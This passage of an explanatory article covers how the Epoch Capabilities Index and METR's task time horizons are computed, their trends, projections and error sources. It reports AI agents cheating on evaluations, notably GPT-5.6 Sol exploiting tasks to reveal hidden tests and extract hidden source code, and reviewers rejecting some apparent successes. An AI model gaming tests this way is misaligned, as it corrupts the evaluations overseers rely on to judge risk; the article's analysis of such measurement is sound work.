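C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured in the same units. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and σ(0) = 0.5, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score rises as C increases. For example, the programming benchmark WeirdML and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points.

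The formula connects two benchmarks through a model tested on both. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1, and an older model's capability is set at 130. The older model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 130. A newer model scores 88% on it. Solving 0.88 = σ(0.1(C − 130)) gives the newer model's capability, C = 130 + ln(0.88/0.12)/0.1, or about 150. The newer model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also about 150. The older model was never tested on the hard benchmark, but the formula predicts it would score σ(0.1(130 − 150)) = σ(−2), or about 12%.

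The newer model connects the two benchmarks because it was tested on both. A later model that scores 88% on the hard benchmark has a capability of about 170. On the easy benchmark it would score 98%, and a model at 180 would score 99%, a difference too small to separate them reliably. With enough overlapping tests, researchers can extend the scale far beyond the range of any one benchmark.

Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit the actual scores on several dozen benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*). The scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add ten to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The calculation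 doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't force the index to rise steadily over time.

A single number per model summarizes benchmark scores fairly well. In Ho and colleagues' original version of the index, it accounted for about 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But it hides differences between skills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first entered the index at 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, as Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

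### The trend and the 2024 acceleration

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of models that set a record on release, using data up to September 2026. The table compares some of those records with the line. The last row extends the line to November.

| Release | Model | ECI | Trend line |
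|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 168 |

*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported the record score of 174. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. The new record is about six points above the trend line, or five months ahead of it, but still just inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record, 164.5 to 174.1. Some of the gap may also come from revisions, since Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 in this way, and the trend line predates both figures. This one record is therefore only weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

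The evidence for an earlier acceleration, in 2024, is better. Epoch AI first estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, although it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, with progress 1.95 times as fast after it, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly found one 38% of the time on average, so any break it finds needs support from other measures.

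Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of progress and checks how well different curves, fitted to earlier models, predict later ones. On three of the measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests), the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. These three measures are not independent, because the mathematics index shares several tests with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They also all focus on verifiable tasks in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best.

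The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Steady progress on WeirdML suggests the acceleration may be limited to the skills that companies trained hardest. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models before the change, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

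### What a point means

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a rise from 140 to 150 should in theory be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. That equality depends on the formula, and no separate measurement confirms it. A score is meaningful only when compared with another model's score, and the scale has no maximum.

Under the formula, one extra index point multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by e^α, an increase of about 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI. A year's progress of 14 points triples the odds on WeirdML and multiplies them by about 19 on ARC-AGI. A model that starts at 50% on both would reach about 75% on WeirdML and 95% on ARC-AGI, so the same index gain can saturate one benchmark and leave plenty of room for improvement on another.

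Epoch AI also offers a rough conversion to task length, based on past models: when it launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. Epoch AI cautions that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. A high score also doesn't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two that top the index.

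### How the choice of tests shapes the trend

A benchmark is useful to its makers only if current models fail part of it. Epoch AI likewise looks for tests that models have not yet saturated. No one could rank the best models without such tests, but choosing tests this way can also distort the trend.

Choosing test questions that an existing model failed can make later models look more capable than it when they aren't. Suppose two equally capable models can each answer 500 of 1,000 candidate questions, including 400 that both can answer. If the test keeps only the 500 questions that the older model failed, the older model scores 0%. The newer model can answer 100 of them, so it scores 20% despite being no more capable. If every new generation of tests were built this way, an index combining them would rise somewhat too fast. Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, excluded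 questions that leading models could already answer. The best score on it rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026, according to Timothy Lee, and some of the early gains may have come from this selection. The effect on the ECI should be smaller, because it also includes tests that weren't filtered this way.

The top of the scale is also uncertain, because when every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, researchers can tell that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think this probably makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Those benchmarks are the ones that separate the best models, so the latest part of the trend line depends on the least certain difficulty estimates.

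To test how much its results depended on the choice of benchmarks, the study dropped some at random and repeated this 100 times. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year on its scale, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results AI companies publish than on benchmarks the companies ignore. That difference is less than three months of progress and was not statistically significant. The trend up to 2025 therefore doesn't seem to come from a few unusual tests or from heavy tuning for popular ones.

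But random samples from a collection share the collection's biases. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and covers only part of economically useful work. The weights are also partly arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Abilities that are hard to score automatically, such as research judgement, rarely become benchmarks. If models improve more slowly at those abilities, the index can keep rising by 14 points a year without reflecting the slower progress.

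## Task time horizons and their doubling

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in hours of human work, so it can be understood without comparing the model to others. METR calculates it from agents' success rates on tasks that people have also been timed doing.

### Timing people and running agents

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks. The shortest are 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. METR wrote these to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 software tasks, from HCAST, take between a minute and 30 hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

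METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. People failed nearly half of their attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and those attempts don't count towards the length. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers had to estimate the time.

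The agents get the same instructions and tools as the people did. Before the main test, METR tries each model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. In the original study, each agent made about eight attempts at every task. METR now runs six attempts per task, or roughly a thousand runs per model, and the process takes at least one to two weeks. METR spends part of that time looking for runs in which the agent got a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and reviewers rescore those runs.

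Every run has to count as a success or a failure, so when a task gives a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at the human level. On RE-Bench problems, for example, an agent passes if it matches the average score people reached after seven to nine hours.

### From success rates to a horizon

The next step is to fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

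Here t is the time the task takes a person, σ is the same logistic function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR fits h and β separately to each agent's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula closely resembles Epoch AI's, but Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people needed.

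Some tasks are near copies of one another, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. Sixteen tasks from one family together count as much as four unrelated ones.

GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. METR has put the average value of β at roughly 0.6, which means that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. With that slope, the formula gives these predictions for GPT-5 on some of METR's tasks.

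| Task | Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 99% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 91% |
| Write a script that converts data, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 68% |
| Any task at the horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours | 25% |

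The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Solving β · (log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4 for t puts it 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, which makes it about five times shorter, or 28 minutes for GPT-5. In the original study's data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

Many employers would want a success rate far above 80%. At 99%, the same formula gives a horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, or about 40 seconds for GPT-5. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, which doubled every 207 and 204 days in the original study.

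The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings in 74 months, which is one every 6.3 months. The line fitted to all the models gives a slightly longer doubling time, 6.8 months, because o3 is well above the line.

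METR estimates its margins of error by resampling its data 10,000 times, varying which task groups, tasks and runs it includes. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days. The intervals for individual models' horizons are proportionally much wider, but the errors tend to go in the same direction. If the tasks at some length are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the slope of the trend line hardly changes. METR therefore trusts the slope more than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reached the same conclusion by reanalysing the data.

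### What a horizon does not mean

A horizon isn't the length of time an agent can run unattended. Agents that succeed are faster than people, partly because they often write the code in one go, while a person would write, test and revise. An agent could also run all night and fail the task.

Users also can't tell from a model's time horizon whether it will succeed at a particular task. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the range around its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with some tasks but not others.

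METR doesn't count a batch of small, independent tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. The parts of a long task depend on each other, as when a programmer fixes one fault in a complex system and the fix reveals the next.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, who would need longer than someone who already knows the code. A task at an eight-hour horizon would therefore take an experienced employee less than eight hours.

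### The published horizons

The March 2025 study found a long-run doubling time of about seven months, with signs of faster growth at the end of the period. For 2024 models alone, the doubling time was 143 days, or under five months.

The researchers read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's later reasoning model o1. The agent kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, but in only 2 of o1's 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The tasks o1 failed were generally harder, because it could already do the easier ones.

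In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the measurements. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR retested 14 models and kept its old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

On the revised task suite, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, slightly shorter than in the original study because the data now included newer models. For models released since 2023, however, it fell from 165 days to 131, or 4.3 months. The estimated horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, rose from 289 minutes to 320, so the gap between them grew from 5.7 doublings to 6.5 over the same 32 months. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, so that the revised suite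 measures a slightly different trend.

The estimated doubling time depends even more on the starting date than on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2024, the revised doubling time is 89 days, less than half the long-run figure.

The table gives some of the published 50% horizons. The GPT-2 figure comes from the original tasks and the others from the revised ones.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
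|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 (March version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

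When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The suite was close to saturation. Suppose that all 31 long tasks take people exactly eight hours and that β is again 0.6. A model with an 8.5-hour horizon should then solve about 16 of them, a model with a 16-hour horizon about 20, and a model with a 55-hour horizon about 26. The last two models differ by only six tasks, so a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot.

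METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main results: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on tasks in the update that required judgement.

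Some news coverage obscures the size of the change. Newsroom America gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but the chart's long-run line doubles every seven months, and the faster rate applied only to the latest models. A doubling time of 3.6 months is modestly faster than the 4.3 months METR found in January for models since 2023, and slower than the 89-day rate since 2024. The new tasks could account for part of either difference, as they did in January.

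### Other kinds of task

All these horizons come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the idea to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's self-driving system. Most benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both h and β. For these, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and found the h that would produce the published score, given the task lengths. On METR's own software tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those estimated by fitting both parameters, and usually within 25%.

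| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving | measured differently | about 20 months |

A model with a 100-minute horizon in software would have a horizon of only 1 to 2.5 minutes in computer use. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop programs, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Poor tools may explain part of this gap, but agents also did badly on WebArena, a web browsing test where they can read a page's underlying structure as text.

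If time horizons for software and computer use keep growing at the same rate, computer use will stay a fixed number of months behind. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months per doubling, which matches METR's estimate of the lag. We could then turn a software forecast into one for computer use by adding two years. Driving falls further behind software every year because its horizon doubles only every 20 months, and AI couldn't do a job that needed both skills until it was good enough at driving.

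METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, and suggested that agents could reach horizons of days to weeks within five years even in domains where their horizons were then only seconds or minutes. But the data are limited. OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind, many of the human times were estimates, and the benchmarks barely test the main skills of managers or nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The benchmarks may also come from areas where researchers already expected quick progress.

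The measured growth rate can also depend on how human task times are estimated. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of SWE-bench, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, about half the 143 days found for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench Verified were guesses at how long an engineer familiar with the code would take. If those guesses were too low mainly for the easy problems, the horizons of earlier, weaker models would be underestimated, and growth would look faster than it was.

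A time horizon makes no sense for tasks whose difficulty has little to do with their length. On a test of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this shallow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. That would be a poor measure of ability, because a question about a long film may depend on a few moments in it. Pay doesn't work as a substitute for time either. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, o1 did about as well on higher-paying jobs as on lower-paying ones. METR left out benchmarks where, for most models, doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

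### Extending the line to a month of work

In March 2025 METR's straight-line projection reached a month of human work (167 hours) somewhere between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

In spring 2026, METR published a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching 167 hours from there requires log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings. That would take about 24 months at seven months per doubling (spring 2028), about 15 at 4.3 months (summer 2027), and about 12 at 3.6 months (spring 2027). The exact long-run rate is 196 days, slightly under seven months, and using it would bring the spring 2028 date forward by about two months.

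The confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the calculation needs to be repeated from each end of the interval. The last three columns show the months needed to reach 167 hours.

| Starting horizon | Doublings left | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 30 | 18 | 15 |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 24 | 15 | 12 |
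| 55 hours | 1.6 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

The dates now range from late 2026 to late 2028, and the starting horizon affects them about as much as the doubling time does. With a 16-hour start, changing the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 moves the date by a year. With a 4.3-month doubling time, changing the start from 8.5 hours to 55 also moves it by about a year. From a 16-hour start, each month of error in the doubling time shifts the date by 3.4 months, compared with 7.4 months for a line that started from one hour in March 2025, but the uncertainty about the best model's current horizon has grown.

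The November update provides a check on the table. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is a working week of 40 hours, then no model METR had measured by November was near 167 hours, though the earliest date in the table has passed. The increase from 16 to 40 hours is 1.3 doublings within about seven months, which implies a doubling time of five months or less. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and the 16-hour figure was a minimum.

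A task horizon of one working month is 2.1 doublings above 40 hours. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the trend reaches a month in about July 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, in August 2027 if it doubles every 4.3 months, and in early 2028 if it doubles every 7. All three dates are earlier than the window METR projected in 2025. A working year is twelve times as long as a month, so reaching it would take another 3.6 doublings, or 13 more months at the fastest rate and 25 at the slowest.

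All of these dates assume a 50% success rate. If 80% horizons remain about five times shorter than 50% horizons, an agent that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive 2.3 doublings later. That adds about 8 months at the fastest of the three rates, 10 at the middle one and 16 at the slowest, so the dates based on a starting horizon of one working week move to between spring 2028 and mid-2029.

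## How firm the time-horizon numbers are

The projected dates depend on the latest model's horizon and on the doubling time, and METR knows the long-run doubling time much better than it knows any one horizon. If an error makes every horizon c times too long, the doubling time d stays the same, but each projected date comes d · log₂ c too early. An error changes the doubling time only if it affects newer and older models by different factors.

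### One model's horizon

In January 2026, METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa wrote in his METR note on the limitations of the time-horizon chart that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

The revised task suite narrowed that interval, lowering its upper end from 4.4 to 2.3 times the point estimate. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the revised suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the original suite, and used estimates for the rest. METR calculates its intervals as if every task length were exact, so they leave out the error in those estimates.

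That error is large. The statistician Alexander Barry analysed it for METR in March 2026, using tasks that several people had completed or that had both an estimated and a measured time. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. A task that METR lists at 12 hours from an estimate might therefore take 3 hours. Where METR has four successful attempts at a task, averaging them reduces the factor of 3 to about 1.6.

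These errors tend to inflate the best models' horizons, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated. Barry estimated the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.6, but for the leading models he could not rule out reductions as small as zero or as large as 60%. When he instead capped every task length at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%.

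Accounting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR ignores these attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. Still, if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. If it is legitimate to multiply the two corrections, they give Opus 4.6 a horizon of roughly 10 to 11 hours, not far below the published figure.

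The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people only a few minutes, and a logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower. A shallower curve also predicts more success on very long tasks, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to test that prediction. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

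A mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had a similar effect. METR's fitting program penalised extreme fitted values, a technique called regularisation, and this made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The mistake tended to shorten weak models' horizons and lengthen strong ones', which exaggerates growth, but it barely changed the trend. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 131 days in January and 129 days in the data Metavert read in October, which also included newer models.

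A few tasks can change a model's horizon more than any of these choices. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out changes most models' horizons by 5 to 10% but cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from the RE-Bench research problems. Opus 4.5 succeeded at most half the time on four of them, while Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems in general.

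The 80% horizons are even less certain. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of about 15. He argued that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and that the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects much of this variation, because they fit it to all the tasks of each length together. Barry had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that Moss's model counts errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Moss regards his correction as a shift of the whole trend line, but in his exponential forecast it delays 80% success on month-long tasks from early 2029 to late 2030.

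### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but could not settle on a time horizon, because the estimate depends on how METR scores runs with cheating, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

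| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | |

The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about 20 months of progress at 4.3 months per doubling. Under the usual rule, Sol looks slightly weaker than Opus 4.6, which came out months earlier, but under the most generous rule it looks far ahead of every earlier model.

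A run in which the model cheated gives no evidence of whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure assumes it couldn't, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving these runs out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit rises to 11,400 hours, nearly six working years.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and from the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That was a reasonable basis for a judgement about risk, but because METR relied on the trend to reach it, Sol's result can't also serve as evidence for the trend.

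### Reanalyses of the trend

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published in late November 2026, tested how uncertainty about human completion times affects the doubling time. It accounted for the small number of attempts per task, the failed attempts, and the tasks that no one had completed. The doubling time of 131 days changed by less than 10%, or at most 13 days, in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable. If METR's testers as a group differed in speed from the intended standard by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. At 4.3 months per doubling, that would move the projected dates by about five months.

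Moss's model uses the same data as METR's but differs in several ways. It gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1) if growth is exponential. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's approach to a different set of programming tasks and found a doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). But its horizons were much longer than METR's, at 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6 (three times METR's figure) and 24 minutes for GPT-4 (about seven times).

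Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence if they share faults. Nathan Witkin, who wrote the critique *Against the METR Graph*, raises this objection to METR's comparison of benchmarks across domains in an article on the news site Transformer. He argues that many of the benchmarks' human times are guesses, that their tasks are similarly unrealistic, and that AI companies work hard to train models for all of them. His objection doesn't apply to ErnestScribbler's result about how errors in the human times affect the doubling time, because that result doesn't depend on other benchmarks.

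Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen tested another assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, which they allowed only to rise and kept the same for all 26 AI systems. In a second version, they also estimated each task's difficulty separately with item-response theory, a statistical method for analyzing exams that the Epoch Capabilities Index also uses. Both versions predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did. The spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold gain in time horizon within that range takes much less improvement than a tenfold gain above it.

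The change mostly affects models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly GPT-4's generation. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals, while for the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide. The study's results are still consistent with exponential growth. Its estimates of each system's ability, plotted without converting them into hours, matched METR's trend almost exactly after rescaling.

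The flat stretch does make the trend since 2023 harder to estimate. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes lies within it, where a small difference in ability corresponds to a large difference in human time. This may partly explain why METR's revision of the tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon so much. That drop helped shorten the recent doubling time. Tasks longer than those in the current suite could also contain another flat or steep stretch, and METR's straight-line method wouldn't detect it.

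### The objection that a few tasks drive the result

Some critics argue that METR's chart shows little more than each model's overall percentage of correct answers. Most of the leading models' progress in 2025 was between horizons of about one hour and about four, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The critics reproduced nearly the same exponential trend using only each model's overall accuracy, the lengths of the tasks and one fixed slope for every model. They also note that METR published descriptions of the tasks, many of which were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, so a company could train for them deliberately or by accident.

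The arithmetic behind the objection is sound. Fourteen tasks spread evenly over two doublings make seven per doubling, so solving one more task lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 2^(1/7), or 10%. Solving four more instead lengthens it by almost half. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, accuracy and horizon measure nearly the same thing in different units. METR relied on this when it estimated horizons from other benchmarks' overall scores.

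But this doesn't make the trend an artefact of the method. The task lengths are used to convert each model's accuracy into hours, and how fast the hours grow depends on the models' results over time. Fithian and Nguyen point out that release dates aren't used to fit the horizons. If accuracy had stopped improving in 2024, the horizon would have stopped growing too. The choice of a logistic curve doesn't explain the trend either. Barry tried about a dozen reasonable alternatives on Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor of only about 1.5.

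Kwa accepts much of the criticism about the small number of tasks. METR chose a small set of good tasks because writing them and timing people on them was very expensive. He thinks the number was adequate for the original purpose, but that the shortage of tasks over two hours has become a problem as models improve. He thinks the data are good enough to estimate a rate of improvement over several orders of magnitude, but not to rank models whose horizons differ by 10 or 20%. He also warns against treating the 20%, 50% and 80% horizons as separate trends. All three come from one curve with two parameters, so better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

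### Errors that change the slope

Kwa defends the long-run doubling time by arguing that the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would change the slope very little. His colleague Tom Cunningham cautioned that METR could still be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the long tasks have no measured human times.

A rough calculation supports both. Suppose METR has the short tasks right but its estimates for long tasks make the latest model's horizon twice as long as it should be. The table compares doubling times calculated from just two models at a time.

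| Models compared | Months apart | Published doubling time | Doubling time if the later horizon is twice too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and o3 | 74 | 6.3 months | 6.9 months |
| GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 4.9 months | 5.8 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.7 months | 6.4 months |

The error adds about 9% to a doubling time measured over six years but 70% to one measured over nine months, which is enough to make the apparent acceleration disappear. An error in the other direction would mean progress in 2025 was even faster than METR reported.

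ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened if METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers. The listed times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easy ones. As a result, recent models' horizons would also be too short, and the published doubling time would be too long. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

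Changing the definition of the horizon can alter the slope far more than an error in the data would. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human testers, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. It grows faster because it is the task length where the human and AI success curves cross. If both curves are logistic and the human one is 72% as steep, each doubling of the AI's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6, doublings. The result depends heavily on the human failure rates, a part of the data that METR distrusts.

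The slope will also be too steep if companies have trained newer models more on tasks like METR's. Kwa points out that any task a computer can grade can also be used for training. Leaving out METR's public tasks would not reveal the problem, because a company can train on similar tasks without seeing METR's.

Cheating also affects recent models most, since early models rarely passed long tasks at all. According to Metavert's summary of METR's May 2026 risk report, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Any cheating they missed makes the trend line too steep, while rejecting runs on tasks the model could have solved honestly makes it too shallow.

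## Whether capability has a scale on which growth can be measured

With enough honest, carefully timed runs, METR could remove most of these errors and publish horizons accurate to the minute. But people who share the chart usually want to know how fast AI capability is growing. Exact horizons wouldn't settle that, because a rate of growth makes sense only on certain kinds of scale.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

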